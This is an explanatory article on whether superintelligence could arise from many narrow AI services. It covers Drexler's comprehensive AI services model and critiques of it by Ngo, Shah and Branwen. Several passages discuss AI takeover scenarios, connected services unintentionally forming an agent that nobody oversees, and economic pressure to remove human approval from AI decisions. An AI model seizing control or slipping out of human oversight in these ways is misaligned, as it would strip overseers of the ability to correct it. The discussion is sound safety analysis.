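# Could superintelligence emerge from many interacting narrow AI services?

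## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Most writing on the subject describes a single machine. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described one that would outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity and could therefore design still better machines. Many AI systems, each limited to its own kind of work, might together do everything Good's machine would do. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea into a model of "comprehensive AI services". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argued for the idea of "patchwork AGI", in which human-level general capability first appears in a network of agents,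 none of which has it alone.

Whether any of this is plausible depends a good deal on what one means by a service, an agent and a superintelligence.

### Services, models and agents

A service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. The bounds apply to the job and don't limit what the system knows. A translator of engineering manuals has to know some engineering, and Drexler thinks that translation could use knowledge of the world at a superintelligent level, though the system would use all of that knowledge to translate.

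A narrow AI system is competent in only one domain or kind of task. The face recognition that unlocks a phone is narrow because it cannot play Go or translate English into French. A general model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks. A familiar example is the large language model behind a chatbot, which can draft a complaint to a landlord and repair a spreadsheet formula.

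An agent chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. For example, a travel assistant is an agent if it compares flights, pays for one and rebooks when the airline cancels. Good's machine suggests a unified agent, which is one integrated system that plans and acts across all domains toward its own or assigned goals.

These words sort systems by different properties, so a single system can fall under several of them. The travel assistant has a budget and a departure date, and to that extent it delivers a service. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum, also counts agents as services if they learn by trial and reward and work in episodes with a definite end. An agent with open-ended goals and no time limit is not a service. But a general model instructed to translate is one, because Drexler defines services by what they do for a client and doesn't specify how they work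 internally. That is sound software practice, but it means that a world full of AI services need not be full of narrow systems.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task humans routinely do. Superintelligence requires much more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect far smarter than even the most capable people at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with others and judging wisely. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but far from superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

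Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do, a gap Bostrom compares to the one between people and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the paraphrase in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

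A superintelligence made of services would be a collective one, at least at first. Each service is limited by design, so anything the whole can do beyond its parts must come from their number and arrangement. A collective does best on work that can be divided and done in parallel, but its members must spend effort communicating. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only slightly sooner than one. Perhaps, then, a fast enough individual could do anything a collective could. A group's variety of knowledge and approaches is a possible counterexample, but a doubtful one according to *Superintelligence 5*, since a single fast system could also vary its approach from moment to moment.

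Companies illustrate both the strengths and the limits of collective intelligence. AISafety.info's introductory explainer, *are corporations superintelligent*, notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into human-sized pieces. However, no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. The first limit comes from how slowly people work, and it need not apply to software. Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and that a coordinator could in principle deal with every one of them directly, without layers of management. The second limit is harder to dismiss. If some problems can be solved only by a thinker who grasps the whole problem at once, a collection of modest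 services might never solve them, however large or fast it is.

In Bostrom's scheme, the forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks that each can do itself. Their "indirect reach" is the same, because any of them could eventually produce the others. A collective that was good enough at AI research might design a system with the quality of thought it lacked. So superintelligence could first appear in collective form and later take another form.

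### Ways of connecting systems

Separate services form a composite system only when they work on tasks together, which they can do in several ways. Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial analysis report. Producing it requires finding the company filings and market news, extracting figures such as revenue and net income, analysing the trend, and writing the report. A different AI system could do each job.

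In a fixed pipeline, an engineer sets the order of the steps once. The search system passes filings to the parser, the parser passes figures to the analysis program, and the analysis program passes its results to the writer. The pipeline is predictable and inexpensive to run, but it fails on the first filing the engineer did not foresee, such as one that exists only as a blurred scan.

An orchestrator is a component that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, Agent A is the orchestrator. It sends Agent B to search, Agent C parses what B found, Agent D runs code on the figures, and A writes the summary. If a figure is missing, A can send B to search again. The other agents may be quite simple, but much of the intelligence may then be in the orchestrator.

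A market works without a central plan. The client offers a price for the report, and an agent that sells finished reports takes the job and buys the parsing from the cheapest acceptable seller. Prices handle some of the coordination that an orchestrator would otherwise do, much as they pool traders' knowledge on a stock exchange.

An open network has no orchestrator and may have no payment either. The analysis agent receives the question but has no figures, so it looks in a directory for an agent that reads filings and asks it for help. That agent in turn asks a search agent. No person designed this chain, which lasts as long as the job does. The arrangement works only if agents can find one another and share a way of exchanging messages.

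Drexler expects that in real systems, developers will hard-wire some tasks to particular services, and software will match other tasks to services while the system runs.

"Emerge" can mean two things, and the arrangement of the services affects which is possible. Engineers may deliberately combine services into a system with very broad capability, as in Drexler's model, which is largely of this kind. Or the capability may appear in a network that nobody designed as a whole, because many companies released agents for their own reasons and the agents began to use one another. A fixed pipeline can hardly produce this unplanned emergence, while markets and open networks leave plenty of room for it. An orchestrator could produce either kind. Tomašev and colleagues suppose that adding a smarter orchestrator to an existing network might quite suddenly turn scattered skills into general capability.

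They worry more about the unplanned case, since developers who assemble a system deliberately can build in safeguards, while a capability that nobody planned may go unrecognised. The distinction also affects what an experiment can show. A team that builds a successful system of a hundred agents learns something about deliberate composition but little about networks without a designer.

### A test for collective capability

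The unrestricted claim that a group of limited members can exceed any individual is true but uninteresting. Drexler observes that today's superhuman competence is found in organisations, and he cites Adam Smith on the division of labour in making pins. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there.

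Most of the experiments that AI Impacts collects suggest that groups solve problems better than individuals. In 1932 Shaw gave simple reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. The suggestions that groups rejected were usually wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at puzzles like twenty questions, though groups of four did no better than pairs. Superintelligence has to mean more than outperforming one person, because a large hospital already does that.

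Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence admits "an ensemble of networked computers" but excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and in many fields do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence instead measures a system against every current cognitive system, including organisations. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* found this strange, which seems fair, because the standard then rises as institutions improve and differs between kinds of entity.

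A more usable comparison is between a composite system and its own members. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks which no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general intelligence. With a condition about people added, the test runs as follows. A composite system counts as evidence only if

- it does what no member can do alone,
- it does so over a broad range of domains, and
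- humans do not supply the missing ability.

Producing more of the same output does not meet the first condition. AI Impacts also lists the example of ten therapists, who see ten times as many patients as one. Ten copies of a translation program would likewise produce more translations, but one copy could translate anything that they could. The financial report meets the first condition if none of the four systems could produce it alone, but the network that writes it lacks breadth because it provides only a financial service.

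The condition about people is the hardest to apply. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial, because a group of AI systems with a capable person in the loop may easily reach general capability. They still accept a weaker sense of patchwork AGI, in which the AI collective sets the objectives, coordinates the work, and gives people only narrow expert jobs or physical tasks. On the stricter test, a technician can replace a failed server without weakening the evidence, but an editor who notices that the report has confused two companies and corrects it has supplied an ability the system lacked.

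A composite that met all three conditions would show that combining narrow services can produce broad capability. To count as a superintelligence, it would also have to far outperform the best humans.

### What the parts are

The four systems behind the financial report could be built very differently without the client noticing. They might all be narrow: a search index, a document parser, a statistics package and a program that turns tables into sentences. If some larger combination of such parts passed the test, generality would have emerged from components that lack it. Only composites of narrow parts can directly support the claim in this plainest form.

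The four agents could instead be general models that developers have specialised with prompts and tools. The instructions, tools and control steps around a model are called scaffolding. Tomašev and colleagues note that scaffolding a model for one domain may make it worse at others, so that it becomes a specialist in effect. If such a group did well, that would show that dividing the work helps, but not that generality can be assembled from pieces, because each piece was already quite general. The first condition of the test also becomes harder to apply. If the parsing agent cannot write the whole report merely because it has no search tool, a single model with all the tools might do the work of all four.

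The four could also be copies of one general model with different assignments. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to conflict with each other less than the members of a mixed group would. But copies share the same training, so they largely lack the diverse knowledge that was the strongest reason to expect a group to outperform one fast individual. When many copies outperform one, that is evidence about how capability grows with numbers and organisation. It helps us judge whether general AI could lead to superintelligence, but hardly helps us judge whether narrow services could lead to general AI.

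## Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote his 2019 report as a series of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its forty sections are loosely connected, but most rest on one line of reasoning. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), the slides for a workshop talk that January, sets out this reasoning as a series of questions with very short answers. AI systems come from research and development (R&D). They perform tasks, and in time they will be able to perform the tasks that people do now. R&D also consists of tasks, so AI will come to develop AI, and the technology will improve recursively. The eventual result is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where "comprehensive", according to the slides,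 plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. These services would cover any task a client might bring, including developing new services.

### Automating AI research one task at a time

Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and so will speed up AI research itself. He regards this as fairly uncontroversial, since anyone who expects AI to take over human work in general has no reason to exempt the work of AI researchers.

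The tasks include designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. Developing a product adds others, such as consulting users, building and testing prototypes, and answering customers. These tasks are loosely coupled, meaning that each can be done with little knowledge of the others, and none requires competence at everything. A narrow system could therefore take over each one.

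By 2017, researchers had built systems that discovered new network architectures, found better rules for adjusting a network during training, and tuned settings that engineers would otherwise have adjusted by trial and error. Each system was narrow and searched a space of possibilities that a person had defined. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought narrow search could still matter a great deal because it shortens the time between having an idea and learning whether it works.

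Suppose that one program finds a better architecture, and engineers use it to train a better program for designing chips. The new chips then make the next architecture search cheaper. AI has now helped improve AI, though neither program has rewritten itself. As software takes over more of the tasks, each cycle gets faster, and people move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how much progress each hour of human effort could then yield. This would be the "intelligence explosion" that Good predicted, but it would come from many programs rather than from a single ultraintelligent machine that designs better machines.

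Drexler argues that one self-improving system would be no simpler to build than a set of separate services, because drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside it. A self-improving agent would need all the functions of an automated research laboratory, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the whole system autonomous.

Drexler also argues that in the usual story of an AI takeover, the agent becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and seizing control of it. At that earlier stage, its developers would have an excellent tool for building AI systems, experience with its weaker predecessors, and no dangerous agent. They could seal the tool in a box and let it work on itself, but it would have more obvious uses in their existing development work.

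This shows fairly convincingly that rapid improvement doesn't require a self-modifying agent. It is weaker as a forecast of the last stages of automation. If choosing what to investigate next requires understanding the whole field, the system that takes over that task may resemble the general researcher Drexler hoped to do without.

### A service that develops services

To explain how faster AI research could lead to general intelligence, Drexler separates two things that people usually mean by "intelligent". We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Learning and competence go together in humans, but an expert who took a drug that stopped her from forming long-term memories could still solve hard problems. A released version of an AI program can also be competent without learning, because its developers may fix its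 abilities before release and change them only in the next version.

On this view, general intelligence requires a way to develop new abilities whenever somebody needs them, which development services could provide. It doesn't require any system that can already do everything.

A hospital might want a program to schedule its operating theatres. One service discusses the request with the staff to clarify what they need. Others propose designs, build and train a candidate, and test it. A separate service looks for flaws, and after release another collects complaints for the next upgrade. None of these services could schedule an operating theatre beforehand, and the finished scheduler cannot develop anything. But the same services could then produce a program for a shipyard or a law firm.

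Drexler largely agrees with the objection that a service able to develop any other service is just AGI under a new name. He says that broad, extensible and integrated services would in themselves constitute general artificial intelligence, but he denies that this intelligence has to belong to an agent. He describes it as a pool of functions that many development services provide together. Whether each of those services could remain modest is an empirical question, and his report proposes a design for such a pool but doesn't demonstrate one.

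### Knowledge without plans

Drexler insists on keeping the systems that develop AI products separate from the products themselves, partly for ordinary engineering reasons. A translation program doesn't need the systems that build translation programs, and including them would be a burden. Development can also draw on far more data and computing power than any single use of the product.

Self-driving cars illustrate the advantage of learning centrally. A company that gathers data from a thousand cars accumulates driving experience a thousand times faster than one car could, and it spreads the cost of learning over all of them. It can also test the new software before any car uses it. A car that kept modifying its own software on the road would soon be running software that the company had not tested.

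The separation also matters for safety, and the translation example mainly supports this point. Translation is a bounded task, but doing it really well would take a wide understanding of human motives, history, chemistry and sport. Drexler saw early signs of such understanding in Google's 2016 systems, which were narrow and trained to translate. One handled twelve language pairs, and its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever the language. This suggests that the system represented something like the meaning itself.

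A translation system that knew more than any human scholar might catch a veiled threat in a diplomatic letter that every human reader had missed, but it would still have no reason to act on the threat. If its developers train it to translate accurately with little computation, training will tend to remove any effort spent on predicting or influencing the diplomats' next move, because that effort uses computation without improving the translation. Drexler writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He concludes that, for a bounded task, stronger optimisation constrains a system more tightly.

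The training examples, the measure of success and the limits on resources implicitly define a translation system's job, so no one has to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system within bounds.

Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He also accepts that the same knowledge could be extremely dangerous if others used it, for example autonomous corporations pursuing profit without constraint. His reasoning about optimisation has a further problem, which has grown since 2019. It fits a system trained only to translate, but a general model merely instructed to translate keeps all its other abilities, because training has not narrowed it to that task.

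### Tiling task-space

A system with thousands of services needs a way to decide which one should handle a given request. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors in the same space and sending each task to the nearest service. Vectors are lists of numbers that work like coordinates. Neural networks commonly use them to represent images, sentences and molecules, and similar items get similar vectors, so they lie near each other.

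A realistic space might have hundreds of dimensions, reflecting the kind of task, its subject matter, the form of the output, and constraints such as speed or safety. Two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. In this example, the first number measures how much a job involves images, and the second measures how much it involves language. Service A, which labels pictures, is at (1, 0), and service B, a translator, is at (0, 1). A client asks for one-sentence descriptions of photographs, a task at (0.8, 0.6).

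A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. To compute it, one multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors, adds the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(t, s) = (t₁s₁ + t₂s₂) / (|t| |s|)

All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The similarity between the task and A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. For B it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the task should go to A.

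But A can only label a photograph "dog", and the client wanted a sentence. Suppose the system accepts only matches of at least 0.9. Neither A nor B qualifies, so the system passes the request to a development service, which builds a new service, C, for describing pictures. If C sits at about (0.71, 0.71), its similarity to the task is 0.99. Its similarity to a neighbouring task at (0.6, 0.8) is also 0.99, up from 0.8 for B, the best earlier match. The first client has to wait while C is trained and perhaps pay for the training, but later clients can use C at once.

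Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering a region of the space of tasks. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps between tiles are services that nobody has built yet. A second layer, beneath these, consists of development services, which have larger tiles but take longer to respond because they have to train something first. Research services form a still deeper layer and look for new architectures and training methods when the standard ones fail. Many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a few large ones, so in Drexler's model general capability does not depend on making any individual system general.

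Finding near neighbours is quick even on a very large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the hundred nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used it to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. However, a poor match does little harm when recommending products from a catalogue. For services, nearness is useful only if it predicts how well the service will do the job. Drexler expects that suitable training could produce such vectors, and he presents this as something to try. He also holds that tiling would remain a good way to think about general capability even if engineers found a better way to match tasks with services.

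Another limit of the method is that it finds one service for each task and does not split tasks into parts. In the toy case, if the client had wanted the labels on the photographs translated, A and B could have done it together without a new service. The system would need an orchestrator to coordinate them, and Drexler does expect high-level services to delegate to narrower ones. Tiling alone shows how an orchestrator could find a service for each part of a task, but not how it would divide the task into parts.

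### The argument from division of labour

Drexler's argument for expecting many services rather than one very large one starts from how knowledge is organised. People can study organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because each subject depends little on the others. The same is true of work. A firm would gain hardly anything by merging the daily tasks of its chemists with those of its accountants, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a fraction of what each group knows.

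Drexler thinks AI systems would specialise even without the slow learning and easy forgetting that might explain why people do. In his view, knowledge and the flow of information form clusters because of the nature of the work, whoever does it. Putting all of it into a single opaque system would rebuild the same divisions inside, where nobody could see them.

Drexler's most striking evidence is a 2017 translation network that used a "mixture of experts", in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The small networks all started with the same structure and no assigned specialties, but during training they came to specialise in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. The design let researchers enlarge the model as much as a thousandfold with little loss of computing efficiency.

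This is good evidence that division of labour helps, even in a task that looks indivisible. It doesn't show that the labour will be divided among separate services. The experts were components of one narrow system that its developers trained as a whole, and a user would have seen only a translator. A single very broad model could be built the same way. Drexler doubted that any one system could generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. This is perhaps the claim in the report that language models cast most doubt on.

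### Why build a unified agent?

People who expect a unified agent, which Drexler calls an "AGI agent", usually argue either that self-improving AI might almost unavoidably become one or that such an agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. Drexler thinks the automation of research answers the worry about self-improvement. He rejects the argument from value, claiming that AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

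Clients want specific jobs done, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these jobs needs every ability an AI system could have. Clients collectively need new abilities as their demands change, and development services provide them. Scientific curiosity and old ambitions may still lead people to build an AGI agent, but economic and military competition reward results, and services deliver them. A comprehensive set of services would include one that coordinates all the others behind one seamless interface, so a user who wanted a single assistant could have one.

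Part of Drexler's argument is true by definition. If "comprehensive" services cover everything useful that an agent could do, an agent can offer nothing more. Drexler says that anyone who disagrees has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. But the definition does not determine whether services or agents would be cheaper, faster or available earlier, and the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have questioned his conclusion on those grounds.

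Drexler argues that a single AGI agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. The agent would need the same abilities as all the services together, along with the same means of coordinating them. Its builders would then have to compress all of this into one autonomous system and give it goals that motivated every useful task and no harmful one. Calling the system "an agent" hides this complexity but does not reduce it. Separate components are also easier to manage, because developers can test them one at a time, reuse those that work, and set independent systems to criticise one another's proposals.

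Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a unified agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. But he expects such an agent to arrive only after superintelligent services already exist.

### Prediction, recommendation and risk

The 2019 slides describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated R&D, that its products perform particular tasks, and that this pattern can continue up to a superintelligent level without a sharp break. He recommends that developers follow the pattern deliberately by building from bounded parts, using diverse systems, and having some of them compete with or check others. He considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches how AI already develops, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not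 slow them down.

Drexler writes that superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents, which leaves the strength of his forecast somewhat unclear, since "could" is a much weaker claim than "will". Evidence can also affect his prediction and his recommendation differently. If leading companies invested heavily in a unified agent, that would count against his account of their incentives, though his advice to them might still be sound. If services came to dominate the market, that would support his forecast but would not by itself show that the services were safe.

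Drexler does not present AI services as inherently safe. Anyone with services able to build AI systems at a superintelligent level could use them to build a dangerous agent, so Drexler accepts that CAIS makes such agents easier to build, even though it also makes them unnecessary. Criminals and other hostile users could use the same services as everyone else. Legitimate uses could still destroy jobs, erode privacy or upset the military balance. He also worries about products that harm the people who want them, such as games that AI has made more addictive, and he suspects that there may be no good policy response to these.

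Drexler allows for another danger, that connected services might together begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He sees no clear line between agents and other systems, and he calls for further study of when such behavior could emerge. He thinks the model makes the most extreme risks easier to avoid, but it also suggests that familiar risks, such as accidents, abuse and economic disruption, could arrive sooner and be more acute than people expect.

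### After language models

One month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. By 2023 such models had changed the field, and Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He found that its abstract description of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

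Several developments fit Drexler's model. Language models were already helping to develop other language models, by generating training data and giving feedback on answers, without any model having to modify itself. They had acquired broad knowledge from text without pursuing any goals in the world, which supported his separation of learning from action. Developers were also adapting them to particular jobs with extra training and prompts, roughly as one would expect in a world of services. But the fast, nearly complete automation of basic research that he had described had not yet happened.

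Drexler's concessions concern the systems that provide the services. He had imagined that these would be specialised, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because a general model needs little work to fit it for a narrow role. This keeps the idea of a world of services, but gives up much of the idea that general capability would have to come from combining narrow systems, since individual systems now had most of that capability.

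Drexler also conceded that language models undercut his complexity argument "significantly (but not decisively)". They showed how one system could have a broad range of abilities without its builders assembling them piece by piece. General agents therefore seemed more directly achievable than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely even though services had reduced their value. The models' lack of goals of their own did not reassure him, since a suitable prompt could make them play an agent with terrible goals.

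Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents. He attributed the continued interest in unified agents to inertia, a convenient habit of treating AI as a person, and bragging rights. But the complexity argument had been one of his main reasons for expecting services to come first. With that argument weakened, more of his case rests on the claim that structured systems are better to have. That claim is a reason to build them, but a weaker reason to expect that people will.

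By then he preferred to describe the structure as an "open agency". Tiling had suggested a fairly flat arrangement in which any task might go to any service at any moment. An open agency has more stable patterns of delegation, with models in defined roles passing work to one another, and Drexler thought this was closer to how developers were using language models. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models to do it. They would come to function much like a general agent that served its users faithfully, while remaining a set of parts that people could monitor, correct and replace.

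Drexler has continued in this direction in *AI Prospects*, the newsletter in which he has published since 2024. He introduced a June 2025 article there by remarking that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. This makes the concession about language models part of the theory, by treating the general model as one more specialist whose speciality is breadth. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by someone who has followed him for more than a decade, identifies a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of his thinking.

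Drexler makes that rejection plain in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of twenty-seven articles written over two years. He describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity, and holds that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without needing autonomous agents that have their own agendas. He now recommends starting from good outcomes and reasoning backwards to the steps that would lead there, whereas in 2019 he mainly asked where the ordinary course of AI development was heading.

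## The case that a unified agent arrives first or overtakes

In January 2019, after several conversations with Drexler, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out his doubts about the services model in a blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He summed them up as a dilemma, in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

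Suppose a company wants a treatment for a rare disease but hopes to avoid using a unified agent. It could give the whole request to one very capable service, but that service would have to plan years of work, and the company would depend on the good behaviour of a system with much the same abilities as the agent. Or it could use hundreds of modest services that search papers, predict the shapes of molecules and draft trial protocols. None of these could do much harm alone, but a rival whose single system combines knowledge of the disease, the chemistry and the trial rules might find the treatment first.

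Drexler denies that power alone makes a service unsafe, because he thinks a bounded task can confine even a very knowledgeable system. Most of the case for unified agents therefore concerns performance. Ngo took the bolder position that the first strongly superhuman general system would most likely be an agent with open-ended goals. Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, was more cautious and expected services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them later.

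Ngo started from the only general intelligence we know, humans, who are individuals that pursue open-ended goals and learned by acting fairly freely in the world. If AI progress comes mostly from large-scale search, as human intelligence did through evolution, the result might be similar. Many researchers at the time hoped to reach AGI by training agents in simulated worlds through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The analogy with evolution is a reasonable starting guess but a weak argument. Evolution selected for reproduction, while developers select for whatever sells or impresses their colleagues, and language models gained most of their breadth from text rather than from acting in the world. Ngo also suspected that researchers favour designs with a single goal-directed agent because people naturally think in terms of individuals. Shah found this unconvincing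 because the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely.

### Work that does not divide

Ngo gives writing his own post as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversation and reading. This impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

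Suppose one AI service summarizes Drexler's report and a second service writes about it using the summary. Halfway through a paragraph, the second service needs to establish whether Drexler thinks unified agents are impossible or merely unnecessary, which is unclear from the summary. The first service's answer undermines the previous page, and revising that page raises two more questions. Before long, the services are exchanging so much information that there is little point in keeping them separate.

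Ngo accepts that a superintelligence might have modules. He objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least be able to understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. He argues that such a system would lose to one that had learned its own internal divisions, because people don't understand how the best cognitive structures work. Yet Drexler can't easily drop the requirement, because if a module only has to perform some useful computation, and not a known task, then each lobe of the human brain is a "service", and a person is a system of services with all the usual dangers of an agent.

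### Training the whole system at once

Shah's main argument also concerns learned structure. Engineers building an app that reads street signs aloud could separately train one component to find the text in a photograph, another to recognise the letters and a third to correct the spelling. In end-to-end training, a single network turns the photograph into a sentence, and every mistake in the sentence leads to adjustments throughout the network. Its early layers can then learn to pass on that a smudged character is probably an O but might be a Q. An interface that allowed only one letter per character would lose that information.

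Shah thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better than a structured approach wherever it is possible. End-to-end training had already overtaken structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and it seemed to be doing so in robotics. He claimed that for any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services. This claim covers only performance on the task, and he agreed with Drexler that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

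Two years later he restated the argument in terms of thresholds. He argued that the structured approach usually wins until data, computing power and model size reach a certain level, after which the integrated approach usually does, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. So at any given time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks AI could do. As resources grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks, while engineers assembled new structured systems for harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level or a little past it, and did not try to predict what would happen next.

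Drexler takes the division of labour in human organisations as a model. Shah suspected that people divide large tasks because they have too little brainpower, experience and time for the integrated approach to pay off. A system without those limits might not need to divide them.

However, the successes behind Shah's argument came from narrow systems. They show that a task such as sign-reading works less well when engineers split it into hand-designed steps, which doesn't imply that merging it with an unrelated task such as accountancy would help. Drexler had asked what it would mean to train one system end to end for conversation, driving and AI research, which have different inputs and measures of success. He also thought that training within one application leaves gaps. Children rarely chase balls into roads, so a driving system may see few examples of this, while a separate model of human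 behaviour could learn from playgrounds how children chase balls.

Language models have since weakened the objection, because the single objective of predicting text proved useful for a very wide range of tasks. But Shah's argument still does not show that a unified agent would emerge, because he treats integration and the pursuit of long-term goals as separate, and he thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems that specialise in bounded tasks. If he is right about performance, the result might be fewer and larger services.

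### Shared faculties and new tasks

Even if engineers did find good ways to divide tasks, separate services could still be inefficient. Ngo points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and a nurse both have to follow a story, notice when something doesn't fit and guess what another person wants. If many services need these abilities, merging the services would probably be more efficient than building the abilities again in each one.

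Ngo argues that the merged system would be more efficient still if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. In Drexler's model, a request that no existing service can handle goes to a development service, which trains something new. A human employee given an unfamiliar task can read the instructions, ask a colleague a few questions and start work the same day. An AI system that could do this would not need retraining for each task. Ngo thinks it would no longer be a service in any useful sense, and would instead be the kind of AGI that people were already worried about.

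Bostrom had made a related argument in 2014, in a passage that the independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A modern economy contains so many different tasks that writing special-purpose software for all of them would take a very long time, and some tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's development services are meant to provide that advantage, so his disagreement with Ngo is about speed and cost. A translator that takes a week to train is worth buying for a client with a million pages, but it is no use to someone with one unusual question.

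Ngo overstates the point slightly, because a fast learner that delivers a bounded result still provides a service by Drexler's definition. But the learner would be limited only by its assignment, like a general model that is told to translate.

### The advantages of acting

Branwen's essay draws a slightly different contrast, between "tool AI" and "agent AI". A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to people. Google Maps, the standard example, proposes a route, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent AI acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their users and will also be more intelligent.

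The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step of a process takes a fraction *f* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/*f* times faster. In a trading system where human approval takes half the time, *f* is 0.5, so no improvement to the software will make the system more than twice as fast. The incentive to remove human approval grows as the software gets faster. If the software takes one second to reach a decision and a person takes five minutes to approve it, removing the person makes the process about three hundred times faster, which may justify many extra mistakes.

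In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human contribution has shrunk. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people selected among its suggestions. Around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because an opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the openings.

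This is good evidence that people tend to leave the loop, but not that services merge. A chess program that plays without a grandmaster's help still only plays chess, and a program that trades for one afternoon within a fixed budget is still a bounded service even if nobody approves its trades.

Branwen's argument about intelligence is more original. He offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act when that would help, and can otherwise choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it plans far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. It also leaves out the extra work and resources that agents can require. Branwen admits that systems with more choices are harder to build, can need far more computing power to train, and use up some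 of their data learning how to choose.

He gives many examples of choices that improve learning, such as which parts of an input a network attends to, how long it works on a problem, and which examples it studies next. The gain from choosing examples can be very large. Suppose a program must find an alloy's melting point, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree, and each test shows only whether the alloy melts at a given temperature. Testing random temperatures would take about a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

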